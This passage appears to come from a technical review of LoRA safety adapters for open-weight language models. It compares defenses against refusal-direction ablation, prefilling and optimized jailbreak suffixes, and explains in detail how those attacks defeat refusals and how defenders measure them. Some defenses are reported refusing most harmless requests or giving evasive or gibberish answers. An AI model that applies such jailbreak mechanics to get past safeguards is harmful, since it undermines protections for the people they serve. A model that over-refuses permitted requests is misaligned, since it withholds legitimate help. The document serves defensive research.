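Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained LoRAs for ReFAT (rank 128), ART (rank 64), latent adversarial training (rank 64) and circuit breakers (rank 16). AMRA edits the weights directly to disguise refusal activations and adjust the layers that read them. They list no adapter rank for Booster, which targets harmful fine-tuning.

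Four of the five attacks edit the weights: plain ablation, a variant that removes the same direction with an offset, a method that removes several local directions, and Heretic. The fifth is prefilling. The models answered a set of held-out harmful questions, and a classifier scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. For most of the weight edits, each defense was trained three times, and each attack was run three times on every trained model.

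The table shows part of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Weakest quality score" is the lowest of three shares: coherent answers, answers that directly address the question, and harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse.

| Defense | Harm, plain ablation | Harm, Heretic | Harm, prefilling | Weakest quality score | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 0.936 | 0.864 |
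| ART | 0.160 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.942 | 0.607 |
| Booster | 0.432 | 0.770 | 0.200 | 0.949 | 0.551 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.608 | 0.862 | 0.002 | 0.833 | 0.517 |
| None (base model) | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 0.949 | 0.471 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.797 | 0.909 | 0.098 | 0.950 | 0.459 |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.527 | 0.416 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.961 | 0.291 |

Latent adversarial training has the lowest harm of all under prefilling, at 0.002, but 0.862 under Heretic, slightly worse than the base model. Results under one attack can therefore be a poor guide to results under another. INSEP scores 0.022 under prefilling and 0.171 under Heretic. The Heretic figure is fairly uncertain, since three more adapters trained with the same settings averaged 0.076.

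If harm were the only measure, AMRA would look better than INSEP against every weight edit. But almost half of its answers don't address the question. A harm classifier gives a low score to gibberish, a change of subject or a request for clarification, because none of these helps anyone do harm. The composite score is meant to catch this:

composite = (1 − mean harm) × (weakest quality score) × (share of MMLU score kept, at most 1).

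AMRA's mean harm over the five attacks is 0.063, its weakest quality score is 0.527, and it keeps 85% of the base model's MMLU score, so its composite is about (1 − 0.063) × 0.527 × 0.85 = 0.42. Because the formula multiplies by the weakest quality score, a defense can't make up for incoherent answers by doing well on other measures.

Other models show the same problem. Latent adversarial training scored 0.004 or less for harm under every attack on Llama-3.2-1B, but it refused about 87% of harmless requests. ART also looked very safe on that model. Brugere and colleagues read a sample of its answers to harmful prompts, and about a third were evasive, such as saying it didn't understand the question. When they tried to continue the conversation after these replies, they never got a harmful answer.

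INSEP's composite score averaged 0.799 over the eight models, compared with 0.563 for circuit breakers, 0.556 for ART and 0.469 for the base models. INSEP scored highest on every model, but its lead over ART was small on Mistral-7B, where its harm scores were between 0.23 and 0.37. With INSEP, Phi-4 refused 22% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for the base model. When the composite includes only the worst attack, circuit breakers narrowly lead on Mistral-7B.

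### Default settings and reimplemented defenses

Circuit breakers at their default settings barely changed Qwen2.5-7B, although they blocked nearly all single-direction attacks on Llama-3-8B in tests by Muhamed and colleagues. Some of this difference is due to the model, since the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B in the same tests was still 77.6% with circuit breakers.

Tuning can help a lot by some measures. Brugere and colleagues tried about 100 settings each for INSEP and four of the other defenses on Qwen2.5-7B. The best version of circuit breakers raised the composite from 0.459 to 0.763 and cut harm under Heretic to 0.011. But its harm score under plain ablation was still 0.824, so an attacker could use that older method, which takes less compute. The search ranked settings by their results on only two of the attacks, neither of which was plain ablation. The other two circuit-breaker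 versions in the top three hardly improved. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

The low scores for ReFAT and ART need similar caution. Neither has public code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt both from their papers. Their ReFAT scored 0.734 under plain ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, while the released Llama-3-8B version let through only 4.4% of requests when Muhamed and colleagues removed the direction once. The models and measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the rebuilt version is weaker. Both groups did find that Heretic defeats ReFAT. Brugere and colleagues consider ART's published learning rate too low for a LoRA, but they raised it on only two of the eight models.

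The comparison also leaves out RepBend, DeepRefusal, extended refusal and decoy directions. RepBend is the most important omission because it resisted Heretic so well on Llama-3-8B. INSEP's designers chose the attacks, the default settings and the composite score, so an independent test might rank the defenses differently. Including prefilling favors INSEP, which trains for it. Without prefilling, INSEP still came first on seven of the eight models, but ART moved narrowly ahead on Mistral-7B.

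### Attackers INSEP hasn't faced

The attackers in the benchmark estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlap with INSEP's training data. Real attackers might use different prompts. In a smaller test on Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker used a separate collection of prompts, and the harm score was still only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the base model. The same test on larger models would be useful.

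INSEP normally hides the difference only at the last token of the prompt. When attackers could search the last five positions on Llama-3.2-1B, the worst harm score was 0.328, still well below the base model's 0.795. Training the adapter on all five positions reduced that score to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150. An attack that removes several local directions was the most effective against INSEP on four of the eight models, probably because its loss deals with only one direction at a time.

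Every attacker estimated the direction on the defended model, but none used optimization to search that model for a direction that stops it from refusing, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on undefended models. No one tried the eight-round attack on INSEP either. Training on harmful examples remains an easier attack for anyone able to train the model. After 100 steps of this training, the INSEP version of Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717, almost the same as the base model's 0.727.

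## Does the adapter still refuse once an answer has begun?

Prefilling, unlike removing the refusal direction, doesn't require access to the model's weights or activations. The attacker supplies the start of the answer, and the model continues from it as it would from its own output. If an adapter works mainly by making the first few words safe, it may offer no protection once the attacker has chosen those words.

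### What a supplied opening changes

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the attack through the model's next-token probabilities. For a request x, the attacker fixes the first k tokens of the answer, ŷ₁ to ŷ_k, and the first token the model generates comes from

P(y_{k+1} | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_k).

To see why this can defeat an adapter, split the probability of a harmful answer h with T tokens into two factors:

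P(h | x) = P(h₁, …, h_k | x) × P(h_{k+1}, …, h_T | x, h₁, …, h_k).

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h is the probability of h's first k tokens times the probability of the rest given those tokens. Safety training can make this product tiny by shrinking either factor. Prefilling the response with the first k tokens sets the first factor to 1, so safety training then helps only if it has reduced the second.

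Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request by either refusing or agreeing to help, and the rest of the answer is harmless if it refuses. The table compares two imaginary adapters.

| | Base model | Shallow adapter | Deep adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an agreeing opening | 40% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of a harmful continuation after that opening | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Harmful answers to the plain request | 36% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
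| Harmful answers after prefilling | 90% | 90% | 5% |

On 500 plain harmful requests, both adapters would most likely give no harmful answers, so the test wouldn't show a difference between them. But when the start of the answer is prefilled, the shallow adapter does no better than the base model.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real safety training often looks like the shallow adapter, a problem they called shallow safety alignment. They compared the pre-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the chat versions, which the models' makers had trained for safety without a separate adapter.

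On 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with a single phrase 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then started the answers of the pre-trained models, which had no safety training, with refusal phrases like these. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A pre-trained model will usually continue a refusal that has already begun, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing the first few words.

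To check whether it had done so, they gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every position. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and pre-trained versions give to v as the next token. It is zero if the two versions make identical predictions. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its next words much as the pre-trained model did.

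The training methods help explain this. In supervised training, each token of a refusal follows earlier tokens of the same refusal, so the model is never trained to refuse after a harmful start. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one. The data for ordinary supervised training of a LoRA also lacks examples of refusals that come after a harmful start.

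A prefilling attack supplies the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens, the Llama chat model completed the answer harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

Newer models are still vulnerable when an attacker supplies the opening of the answer. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, using 23 kinds of opening with five variants of each. They used 179 clearly harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed. Neither judge saw the supplied opening, whereas the judge in Kumar and colleagues' prefilling test did.

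With the most effective kind of opening, attacks succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for several other large models. Trying every opening succeeded on nearly all requests to most models, and on 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large recent ones. This took 115 attempts per request, which would raise the success rate even without prefilling, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each plain request 115 times. Most of the large models then gave harmful answers to far fewer requests, though a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family. All of these were complete releases, so the results show what a developer starts with before adding a safety adapter.

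### Training the model to turn back

The remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed is to train on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. Each example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The training minimizes

α × [−log P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)] + (1 − α) × [−log P(y′ | x′)],

averaged over the data, with α = 0.2. The first term makes a refusal likely after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k is zero, which gives ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ and the model's own original answers y′, so that its normal behavior changes as little as possible.

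They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way on 256 harmful examples plus the harmless ones. They fine-tuned the model directly and don't mention LoRA, so this appears to be full fine-tuning. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) under prefilling.

| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

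The KL divergence at later positions also rose, as the theory predicts. General helpfulness fell slightly, with a judge preferring the model's answers to those of a fixed reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Recovery training also helped against attackers who vary the sampling settings until the model strays from its usual refusal. Their success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the same set of requests.

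The method does not require full fine-tuning. DeepRefusal trains a LoRA partly on examples of this kind, and INSEP's loss includes a term for refusing even after the response opens by agreeing.

However, all the openings in that table are shorter than the longest ones in the training data. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer ones in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests, collected answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, and gave the model under test the first part of each. With 500 tokens supplied, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary Gemma model refused at most 1.3%. Recovery training therefore still helped well beyond 100 tokens, but an attacker could weaken its effect by supplying a longer opening.

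This protection was also fragile. After 50 steps of further LoRA training on harmless instructions, the Gemma model's refusal rate with the first 100 tokens of the answer supplied fell from about 90% to 10%. Someone adapting a model for ordinary work could accidentally remove the protection.

### How deep does a LoRA's effect go?

Kumar and colleagues measured depth directly on the LoRA safety adapters they had trained on abliterated models, with standard DPO and with the curriculum. For the token y_t at position t of an unsafe answer, they define the suppression as

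δ(t) = log P_before(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) − log P_after(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where "before" and "after" refer to the model without and with the adapter. A positive value means that the adapter made the unsafe token less likely. Kumar and colleagues averaged this over 200 unsafe answers from their held-out data.

Averaged over the three models, mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. The paper doesn't give the logarithm's base. If it is the natural logarithm, standard DPO made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and the curriculum made it about 8,100 times less likely. The prefilling test supplied the first 20 tokens, so this is roughly where the model has to start resisting on its own.

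Even the standard adapter thus changed more than the opening. This may be because DPO's loss, unlike that of supervised refusal training, includes the unsafe answer. The loss depends only on the total suppression over that answer, so the model can concentrate the suppression at the start or spread it out. The curriculum repeatedly changes the reference model, which forces the adapter to keep adding suppression and may account for much of the difference between 3.3 and 9.0.

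This measurement is limited evidence of safety. It follows only one fixed wording of each unsafe answer, and a model can make that wording very unlikely and still give the same information in other words. The unsafe answers also came from the same collection as the training data. Despite the much stronger suppression, prefilling still got harmful answers from the curriculum adapters between 15% and 29% of the time.

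### Checking again partway through

Any-Depth Alignment checks the answer while the model is writing it, without changing the model's weights. Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, with a short marker called the assistant header showing where the assistant's turn begins. Refusal training teaches the model to decide at that marker whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often triggers a refusal.

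They built two defenses on this. The rethinking version pauses at regular intervals, inserts the marker in a temporary copy of the answer and generates up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system stops and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. The probe version applies a linear classifier to the activation at the inserted marker to decide whether the answer so far is harmful, without generating extra tokens.

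On validation data, the classifier was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families when it read the inserted marker. It was consistently less accurate when it read the last token of the answer.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B with 500 harmful tokens supplied. The middle columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused or the detector caught, on two of the four test sets. The last column covers the harmless requests in XSTest.

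| Defense | AdvBench, caught or refused | HEx-PHI, caught or refused | XSTest, refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Recovery training | 58.1 | 47.0 | 12.8 |
| Rethinking | 90.8 | 79.2 | 6.2 |
| Probe | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.4 |
| Separate guard model (Granite Guardian) | 99.6 | 95.6 | 8.6 |

The probe stayed close to 100% with up to 2,500 tokens supplied. The three detectors' figures in the last column seem to count only their own false alarms, since they are lower than the 14.0% that the undefended model refuses. A user would experience both the false alarms and the model's own refusals.

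The two kinds of defense also had different criteria for success. Without a detector, the model had to write a recognizable refusal phrase within the next 50 tokens, so a harmless change of subject counted as a failure. The probe only had to classify the text correctly. According to the paper's appendix, the probe's harmful training answers came from a jailbroken GPT model, as did the test openings, while its harmless ones came from other collections. Part of the probe's near-perfect score could therefore come from recognizing that model's style.

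The probe also worked on answers that the defended models wrote themselves, so style can't be the whole explanation. On Gemma, four prompt attacks succeeded 76.5% of the time on average without a defense, 62.5% with recovery training, 19.5% with rethinking and 2.0% with the probe.

The gap between the two versions was larger on models with weaker refusals. On Ministral-8B, the same attacks succeeded 60% of the time against rethinking but 2% against the probe. Evidently, a model can fail to refuse even when its activations contain a clear sign of harm and the marker gives it another chance.

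### Turning an adapter off during the check

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether this sign of harm depends on an adapter. They trained LoRAs on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, some with harmless instructions and some with harmful answers. They left the LoRA on while the model wrote its answer and switched it off only while the probe read the marker.

Under prefilling, the probe caught almost exactly the same number of harmful answers either way. After 1,000 training steps on harmless instructions, it still caught more than 99% with 100 tokens prefilled. This suggests that the probe relies on something in the base model that the LoRA neither creates nor erases.

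The results were more mixed under prompt attacks. The table shows attack success rates on Gemma after training on harmless instructions. AutoDAN searches for jailbreak prompts that read naturally, and GCG searches for a suffix.

| Training steps | AutoDAN, LoRA on | AutoDAN, LoRA off | GCG, LoRA on | GCG, LoRA off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 42% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
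| 500 | 50% | 38% | 18% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 34% | 12% | 24% |

Switching the LoRA off lowered AutoDAN's success rate at every stage, but doubled GCG's after 500 training steps. So the LoRA does affect the activations that the probe reads, at least on Gemma. Before this training, each attack succeeded against the probe only 2% of the time.

None of these LoRAs was a safety adapter, so the experiment doesn't show where a safety adapter's protection lies. Turning the LoRA off may also not have removed all its effects. The method normally reuses stored computations for the earlier part of the answer, and if it did so here, those came from the model with the LoRA on. A cleaner test would be to train a safety adapter, recompute the whole conversation without it, and check whether the probe gets worse. Repeating this on an abliterated model would show whether the sign of harm remains when the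 base model has lost its refusals.

### Who can still supply an opening?

People who run an open-weight model can always prefill its answer. For hosted models, it depends on the provider, and Anthropic has been withdrawing prefilling since Claude 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that both models return an error when a request prefills the answer, as Claude Fable 5.1 already did. It also lists a restriction on prefilling for Claude Opus 5, and tells developers to put their instructions in the system prompt instead.

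Agno's software, which connects to these models, now adds a user message whenever a conversation would otherwise end with the assistant's words, according to the company's changelog entry *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Even when Anthropic still offered prefilling, it did not allow it for models using extended thinking.

Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, still allowed prefilling. When Zhang and colleagues prefilled 100 tokens of its answers, its refusal rate on AdvBench fell below 25%. Blocking prefilling stops an attacker from writing the start of an answer directly, but a prompt can still get a model to begin by agreeing.

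### Detectors or adapters?

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has good reason to add a detector. On Gemma, the probe did better than recovery training in every comparison above, and it raised few false alarms. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a separate guard model takes nearly half a second to read 10,000 tokens. Some harmful text may reach the user before the first check, but the company could prevent this by holding back each part of the answer until it passes.

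The case for a detector is much weaker for models that people download. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who runs the model can switch the checks off, just as they can switch off a detachable adapter. A merged adapter at least stays in the weights until somebody removes its effect. People who run the model themselves can also always prefill its answers, so a detector is least dependable against the users who can most easily use this attack.

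Zhang and colleagues report no attack designed to fool the probe, and earlier work on disguised activations suggests that one could succeed. Their comparison also leaves out LoRAs trained to refuse partway through an answer, such as DeepRefusal's. They show that a detector can beat one form of recovery training on two older models, which is not enough to show that detectors make adapters unnecessary.

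Safety adapters and Rethinking might work best together. Rethinking was more effective on models with stronger refusals, so an adapter that only improves the start of an answer could help throughout if the system kept inserting the marker. A test would compare the same base model with and without a safety adapter, giving both versions long supplied openings.

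## Does the adapter resist suffixes optimized against it?

A provider can block prefilling, but an optimized suffix can still get the model to write a compliant opening itself. Several studies of LoRA adapters report low attack success rates (ASRs) for such suffixes. The strength of this evidence depends on which model the researchers optimized the suffixes on and how long they searched.

### What a suffix search optimizes

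Let x be a harmful request, s a suffix, and c₁ to c_k the tokens of a compliant opening. The search tries to find the s that maximizes

log P(c₁ | x, s) + log P(c₂ | x, s, c₁) + … + log P(c_k | x, s, c₁, …, c_{k−1}).

Refusal training maximizes a sum of the same form by changing the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the text changes.

The formula doesn't include the harmful answer itself, so the attacker counts on the model to continue from the opening, as it does under prefilling. In the prefilling example, the imaginary shallow adapter continued harmfully 90% of the time after an agreeing opening. If a suffix raises the chance of that opening from 0.1% to 50%, the model gives a harmful answer 45% of the time. With the deep adapter, which continued harmfully only 5% of the time, the same suffix would produce a harmful answer 2.5% of the time, if the suffix affects only the opening.

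Search methods differ mainly in the access they need. *AISafetyLab* (2025) describes GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) as maximizing the probability of an affirmative prefix. GCG requires the model's weights because it uses gradients to estimate which changes to the suffix will help. Random search needs only token probabilities, and PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request, needs only the target model's replies. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that PAIR also produces ordinary conversation, while GCG's suffixes are unreadable strings that no normal user would send.

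A failed search doesn't prove that no working suffix exists, because no search can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² of them.

### Why the source model matters

Trying a suffix optimized on the base model against the adapted model tests only whether the adapter stops that particular suffix. The tester has to search again on the adapted model to find out whether any suffix still works.

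Write P_A for the adapted model's probabilities, c for the whole opening and s_B for the suffix found on the base model. Then

P_A(c | x, s_B) ≤ max_s P_A(c | x, s).

A transfer test measures the left side, while a new search approximates the right side and may stop well short of it. The table gives made-up probabilities that a base model and two hypothetical adapters will begin with a compliant opening.

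| Invented figures | Base model | Narrow adapter | Broad adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Suffix from a long search on the base model | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Suffix from a short search on the model tested | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Suffix from a long search on the model tested | 80% | 70% | 3% |

The narrow adapter has only changed which suffixes the model is vulnerable to. It performs the same as the broad adapter against plain requests and transferred suffixes, and almost the same against suffixes found by a short search. The difference between the two adapters is clear only when a long search is run on the adapted model.

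Transfer tests are still useful for models that a company keeps on its own servers, because the best suffixes available to outsiders may be those optimized on open models.

### Four studies and their search budgets

Two of the studies that test LoRAs with suffixes, *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) and *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), trained adapters for ordinary tasks and tried to preserve the base model's existing refusals rather than add new ones. Kumar and colleagues trained safety adapters on abliterated models, and *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) trained a safety adapter to make suffixes transfer less well between models.

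| Study | Models tested, all with LoRAs | Suffixes built on | Length of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Vicuna and Llama-2 | 1,000 steps |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Apparently each adapted model | 20 steps |
| Kumar and colleagues, GCG | Three abliterated models | The original release of each model | 500 steps |
| Kumar and colleagues, random search | The same three models | Each adapted model | 80 steps |
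| Wertheizer and colleagues, transfer | Five models | 20 models without the adapter | 500 steps |
| Wertheizer and colleagues, new search | The same five models | Each adapted model | 500 steps |

A step involves more work in some searches than in others. In 500 steps, GCG as Kumar and colleagues ran it tries 256,000 suffixes for each request, while their random search tries 1,280. The 20-step search in *SafeAnchor* tries 5,120. Five hundred steps is common for GCG, and *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), the paper on RepBend, also used 500.

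### SaLoRA and SafeAnchor

SaLoRA limits where a task adapter can write. It multiplies the adapter's output by a fixed matrix, so that the layer adds CBAx instead of BAx, with

C = I − UUᵀ.

The 32 columns of U are the main directions of the layer's own output on harmful prompts paired with safe responses. The projection is the same kind used in directional ablation, but it is meant to protect refusals by stopping the new adapter from writing along those directions.

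Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless instructions with an ordinary rank-16 LoRA raised the share of harmful answers to plain AdvBench requests from 1.4% to 11.7%. With SaLoRA, the share was 2.9%. Li and colleagues then used Vicuna and Llama-2 to build universal suffixes, which are meant to work on many different requests, and added them to AdvBench requests. They report that SaLoRA stayed about as safe as the original model and was clearly safer than the ordinary LoRA.

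That is evidence that SaLoRA preserves whatever protection Llama-3.1 had against suffixes from older models, but it doesn't show whether the SaLoRA model resists suffixes optimized against it directly. Suffixes from those older models may also be a mild test. When Wertheizer and colleagues tried suffixes from Vicuna and Llama-2 on the closely related Llama-3-8B, with no adapter, they worked on one and two requests out of 100. Li and colleagues had also used 70% of AdvBench's harmful prompts to compute C. They held out the rest for the plain test, but don't say whether the suffix test also used only held-out prompts.

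SafeAnchor restricts the training rather than the output. It finds the directions in the LoRA's weights that matter most for safe responses, about eight per layer, and removes most of the task gradient along them. After training on each new field, it checks the refusal rate and, if the rate has dropped too far, briefly trains on safety examples again. Guo and colleagues adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law and code in turn, then searched for suffixes that would make it comply with 100 harmful requests. The model refused 78.4% of the requests with SafeAnchor, 54.6% with the best competing method and 31.2% with an ordinary LoRA.

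The ranking is believable, since the gaps are many times larger than the variation over five training runs. The absolute refusal rates aren't, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that 500 steps would lower them. A longer search could also narrow or widen the gaps. If the ordinary LoRA already complies with most requests within 20 steps, extra steps have more room to lower SafeAnchor's refusal rate.

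It's also hard to tell how much of the loss in safety came from the suffixes. The comparison doesn't include the original Llama-2 model under attack, and Guo and colleagues report safety without suffixes only as a composite of refusal, truthfulness and bias scores. SafeAnchor leads its best competitor by 17.8 points on that composite and by 23.8 points under attack. They interpret the larger lead as a sign of extra robustness, but the two figures measure different things. The ordinary LoRA refuses 31.2% of requests with a suffix, and it might not have refused many more without one.

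### Two kinds of suffix test on the same adapters

Kumar and colleagues come closer to a direct test by comparing transferred attacks with re-optimized ones. But the two sets differ in algorithms as well as source model, and the re-optimized set used far fewer requests, so re-optimization alone may not explain the gap in scores.

The curriculum kept its advantage over standard DPO in both kinds of test, so the advantage doesn't come only from making old suffixes ineffective. It is unknown how large the advantage would be after a search as long as the one run on the original releases.

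AnchorRep provides the cleanest comparison, because Wertheizer and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps both on models without the adapter and on the adapted models. They started from the idea that suffixes transfer because different models arrange harmful prompts in similar ways. To measure this, they record a middle-layer activation for each prompt in a set and compute the matrix K of dot products between every pair of prompts. After centering both matrices, the similarity of two models is

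CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √( tr(K₁K₁) · tr(K₂K₂) ).

The similarity is 1 if the two models arrange the prompts in the same way, up to scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. A rank-32 LoRA is trained to lower the similarity between the model it adapts and a frozen second model. Other loss terms pull harmful prompts toward the refusal direction and keep the adapted model's behavior on harmless prompts close to the base model's. Training uses only 30 harmful prompts and no suffixes.

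The table shows ASRs in percent, first without the adapter and then with it.

| Model | Suffixes from 18 other models | New search on the model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34 → 1.0 | 76 → 40 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6 → 0.0 | 86 → 54 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 3 → 0.4 | 42 → 10 |
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 2 → 0.0 | 54 → 42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1.1 | 2 → 2 |

The Mistral results show most clearly that the adapter protects less well against suffixes optimized against it than against older ones. Suffixes that the researchers built on Mistral before adding the adapter worked on 77 of 100 requests without it and on 3 with it, a 96% reduction. When they searched for new suffixes on the adapted model, the ASR was 40%, a reduction of slightly less than half compared with the same search on the base model.

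(One caption in *AnchorRep* describes the older suffixes as optimized on the defended model. The description of the attack and the counts for each source model indicate that they came from the undefended one.)

The transfer figures for the other models are less useful. Those suffixes rarely worked even on the base models, so a near-zero success rate with the adapter is no evidence of a defense. The suffixes may have been weak. In the transfer experiment, Vicuna's own suffixes succeeded on 5% of requests to Vicuna without the adapter, while the later search succeeded on 86%, also after 500 steps. The two experiments used different implementations of GCG, which might explain some of the gap.

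The explanation for AnchorRep's success against transferred suffixes is also open to doubt. Greater similarity went with more transfer within a family of models (a rank correlation of 0.91), but with less transfer between families (−0.34). And when Wertheizer and colleagues dropped the similarity term on Mistral, transferred suffixes still never worked, although the model refused far more harmless requests. The pull toward the refusal direction may therefore explain much of this resistance. If so, directional ablation could seriously threaten this adapter, but it wasn't among the attacks tested.

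### Attackers who see only the replies

Access to gradients didn't always give the attacker an advantage. Wertheizer and colleagues also ran PAIR and TAP, a related method that explores several lines of rewriting at once, against each adapted model. On Mistral, the adapter lowered PAIR's ASR only from 76% to 66% and left TAP's at 58%. Both rates were higher than the 40% that GCG reached with full access to the weights.

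GCG suffixes almost never worked on Llama-3, with or without the adapter. Of the two attacks that rewrite the request, TAP succeeded 50% of the time on the base model and 42% with AnchorRep, while PAIR dropped from 50% to 0%. An adapter that appears to resist suffixes can thus still be vulnerable to rewritten requests, and its result against one rewriting method doesn't predict its result against another.

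Other defenses also did well against transferred suffixes. Retrained circuit breakers let through 1.0% of them on Mistral, the same as AnchorRep, but 22% of the Mistral model's answers to harmless requests were gibberish, as were 77% of the Llama-3 model's. The paper reports results for re-optimized suffixes only for AnchorRep, so it doesn't show which of these adapters would best resist suffixes optimized against it.

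Even the attack success rates from re-optimized attacks are lower bounds, because GCG, PAIR and TAP are general methods and none of them exploited how AnchorRep works. Nasr and colleagues fully or substantially broke 12 published defenses with attacks tailored to each defense. They don't single out adapters, but their criticism of researchers for reusing fixed sets of old jailbreaks applies equally to fixed sets of suffixes.

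### How a suffix works inside the model

A suffix of apparent nonsense can undo safety training because it acts on the closing tokens, which come between the user's text and the model's answer. The model collects information from the conversation at these tokens, and researchers usually measure the refusal direction there too.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, with some checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. These were complete releases without a safety adapter. At each layer, the attention output Y at the last of the closing tokens is a sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point. If the suffix contributes Y_s, its share is

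D_s = (Y_s · Y) / ‖Y‖²,

and the shares of all the parts of the prompt add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request contributes (0, 1) and nothing else matters. Then Y is (3, 2), the suffix's share is 11/13, or 85%, and the request's is 15%.

GCG suffixes had shares more than 1.5 times those of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. In successful attacks, the harmful request's share shrank to almost nothing from the early layers onward. Earlier studies, including Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction, had found that jailbreaks move the activations at this position away from directions linked to harm. Ben-Tov and colleagues explain this effect more directly by proposing that little of the request reaches the position where refusal is normally determined.

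Two interventions suggest that this causes the jailbreak. Blocking attention from the suffix to the closing tokens made nearly all of 1,000 successful attacks fail, while blocking other paths from the suffix had much less effect. Copying the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one with the same request made most of the failed attacks succeed.

Suffixes can also strengthen an attack after the model has begun to comply. When Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled a compliant opening, adding a GCG suffix made the attack more effective, and blocking the same path stopped most of these attacks too. The earlier calculation for the deep adapter assumed that the suffix affected only the opening, so it probably overestimates the adapter's resistance.

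Amplifying a model's refusal response to a harmful request achieves little if the suffix lets hardly any information about the request reach the closing tokens. CodeAttack caused a similar problem for HARC by hiding the harm from the start. A safety adapter might do better if it learned to keep attending to the request despite the suffix, or to recognize harm later, in the model's answer. No study here measures these attention shares before and after adding a safety adapter, though the calculation takes only one pass through the model per prompt.

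Ben-Tov and colleagues tried a remedy that requires no training. The remedy scales down the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the closing tokens while the model runs. On a set of attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time, the ASR fell to 9% for Gemma, 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama, and scores on two general benchmarks dropped by at most about two points. But all the suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models. An attacker with the weights could switch the remedy off, or leave it on and search for suffixes that spread their influence over more links.

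## Can many examples in a long prompt override the adapter?

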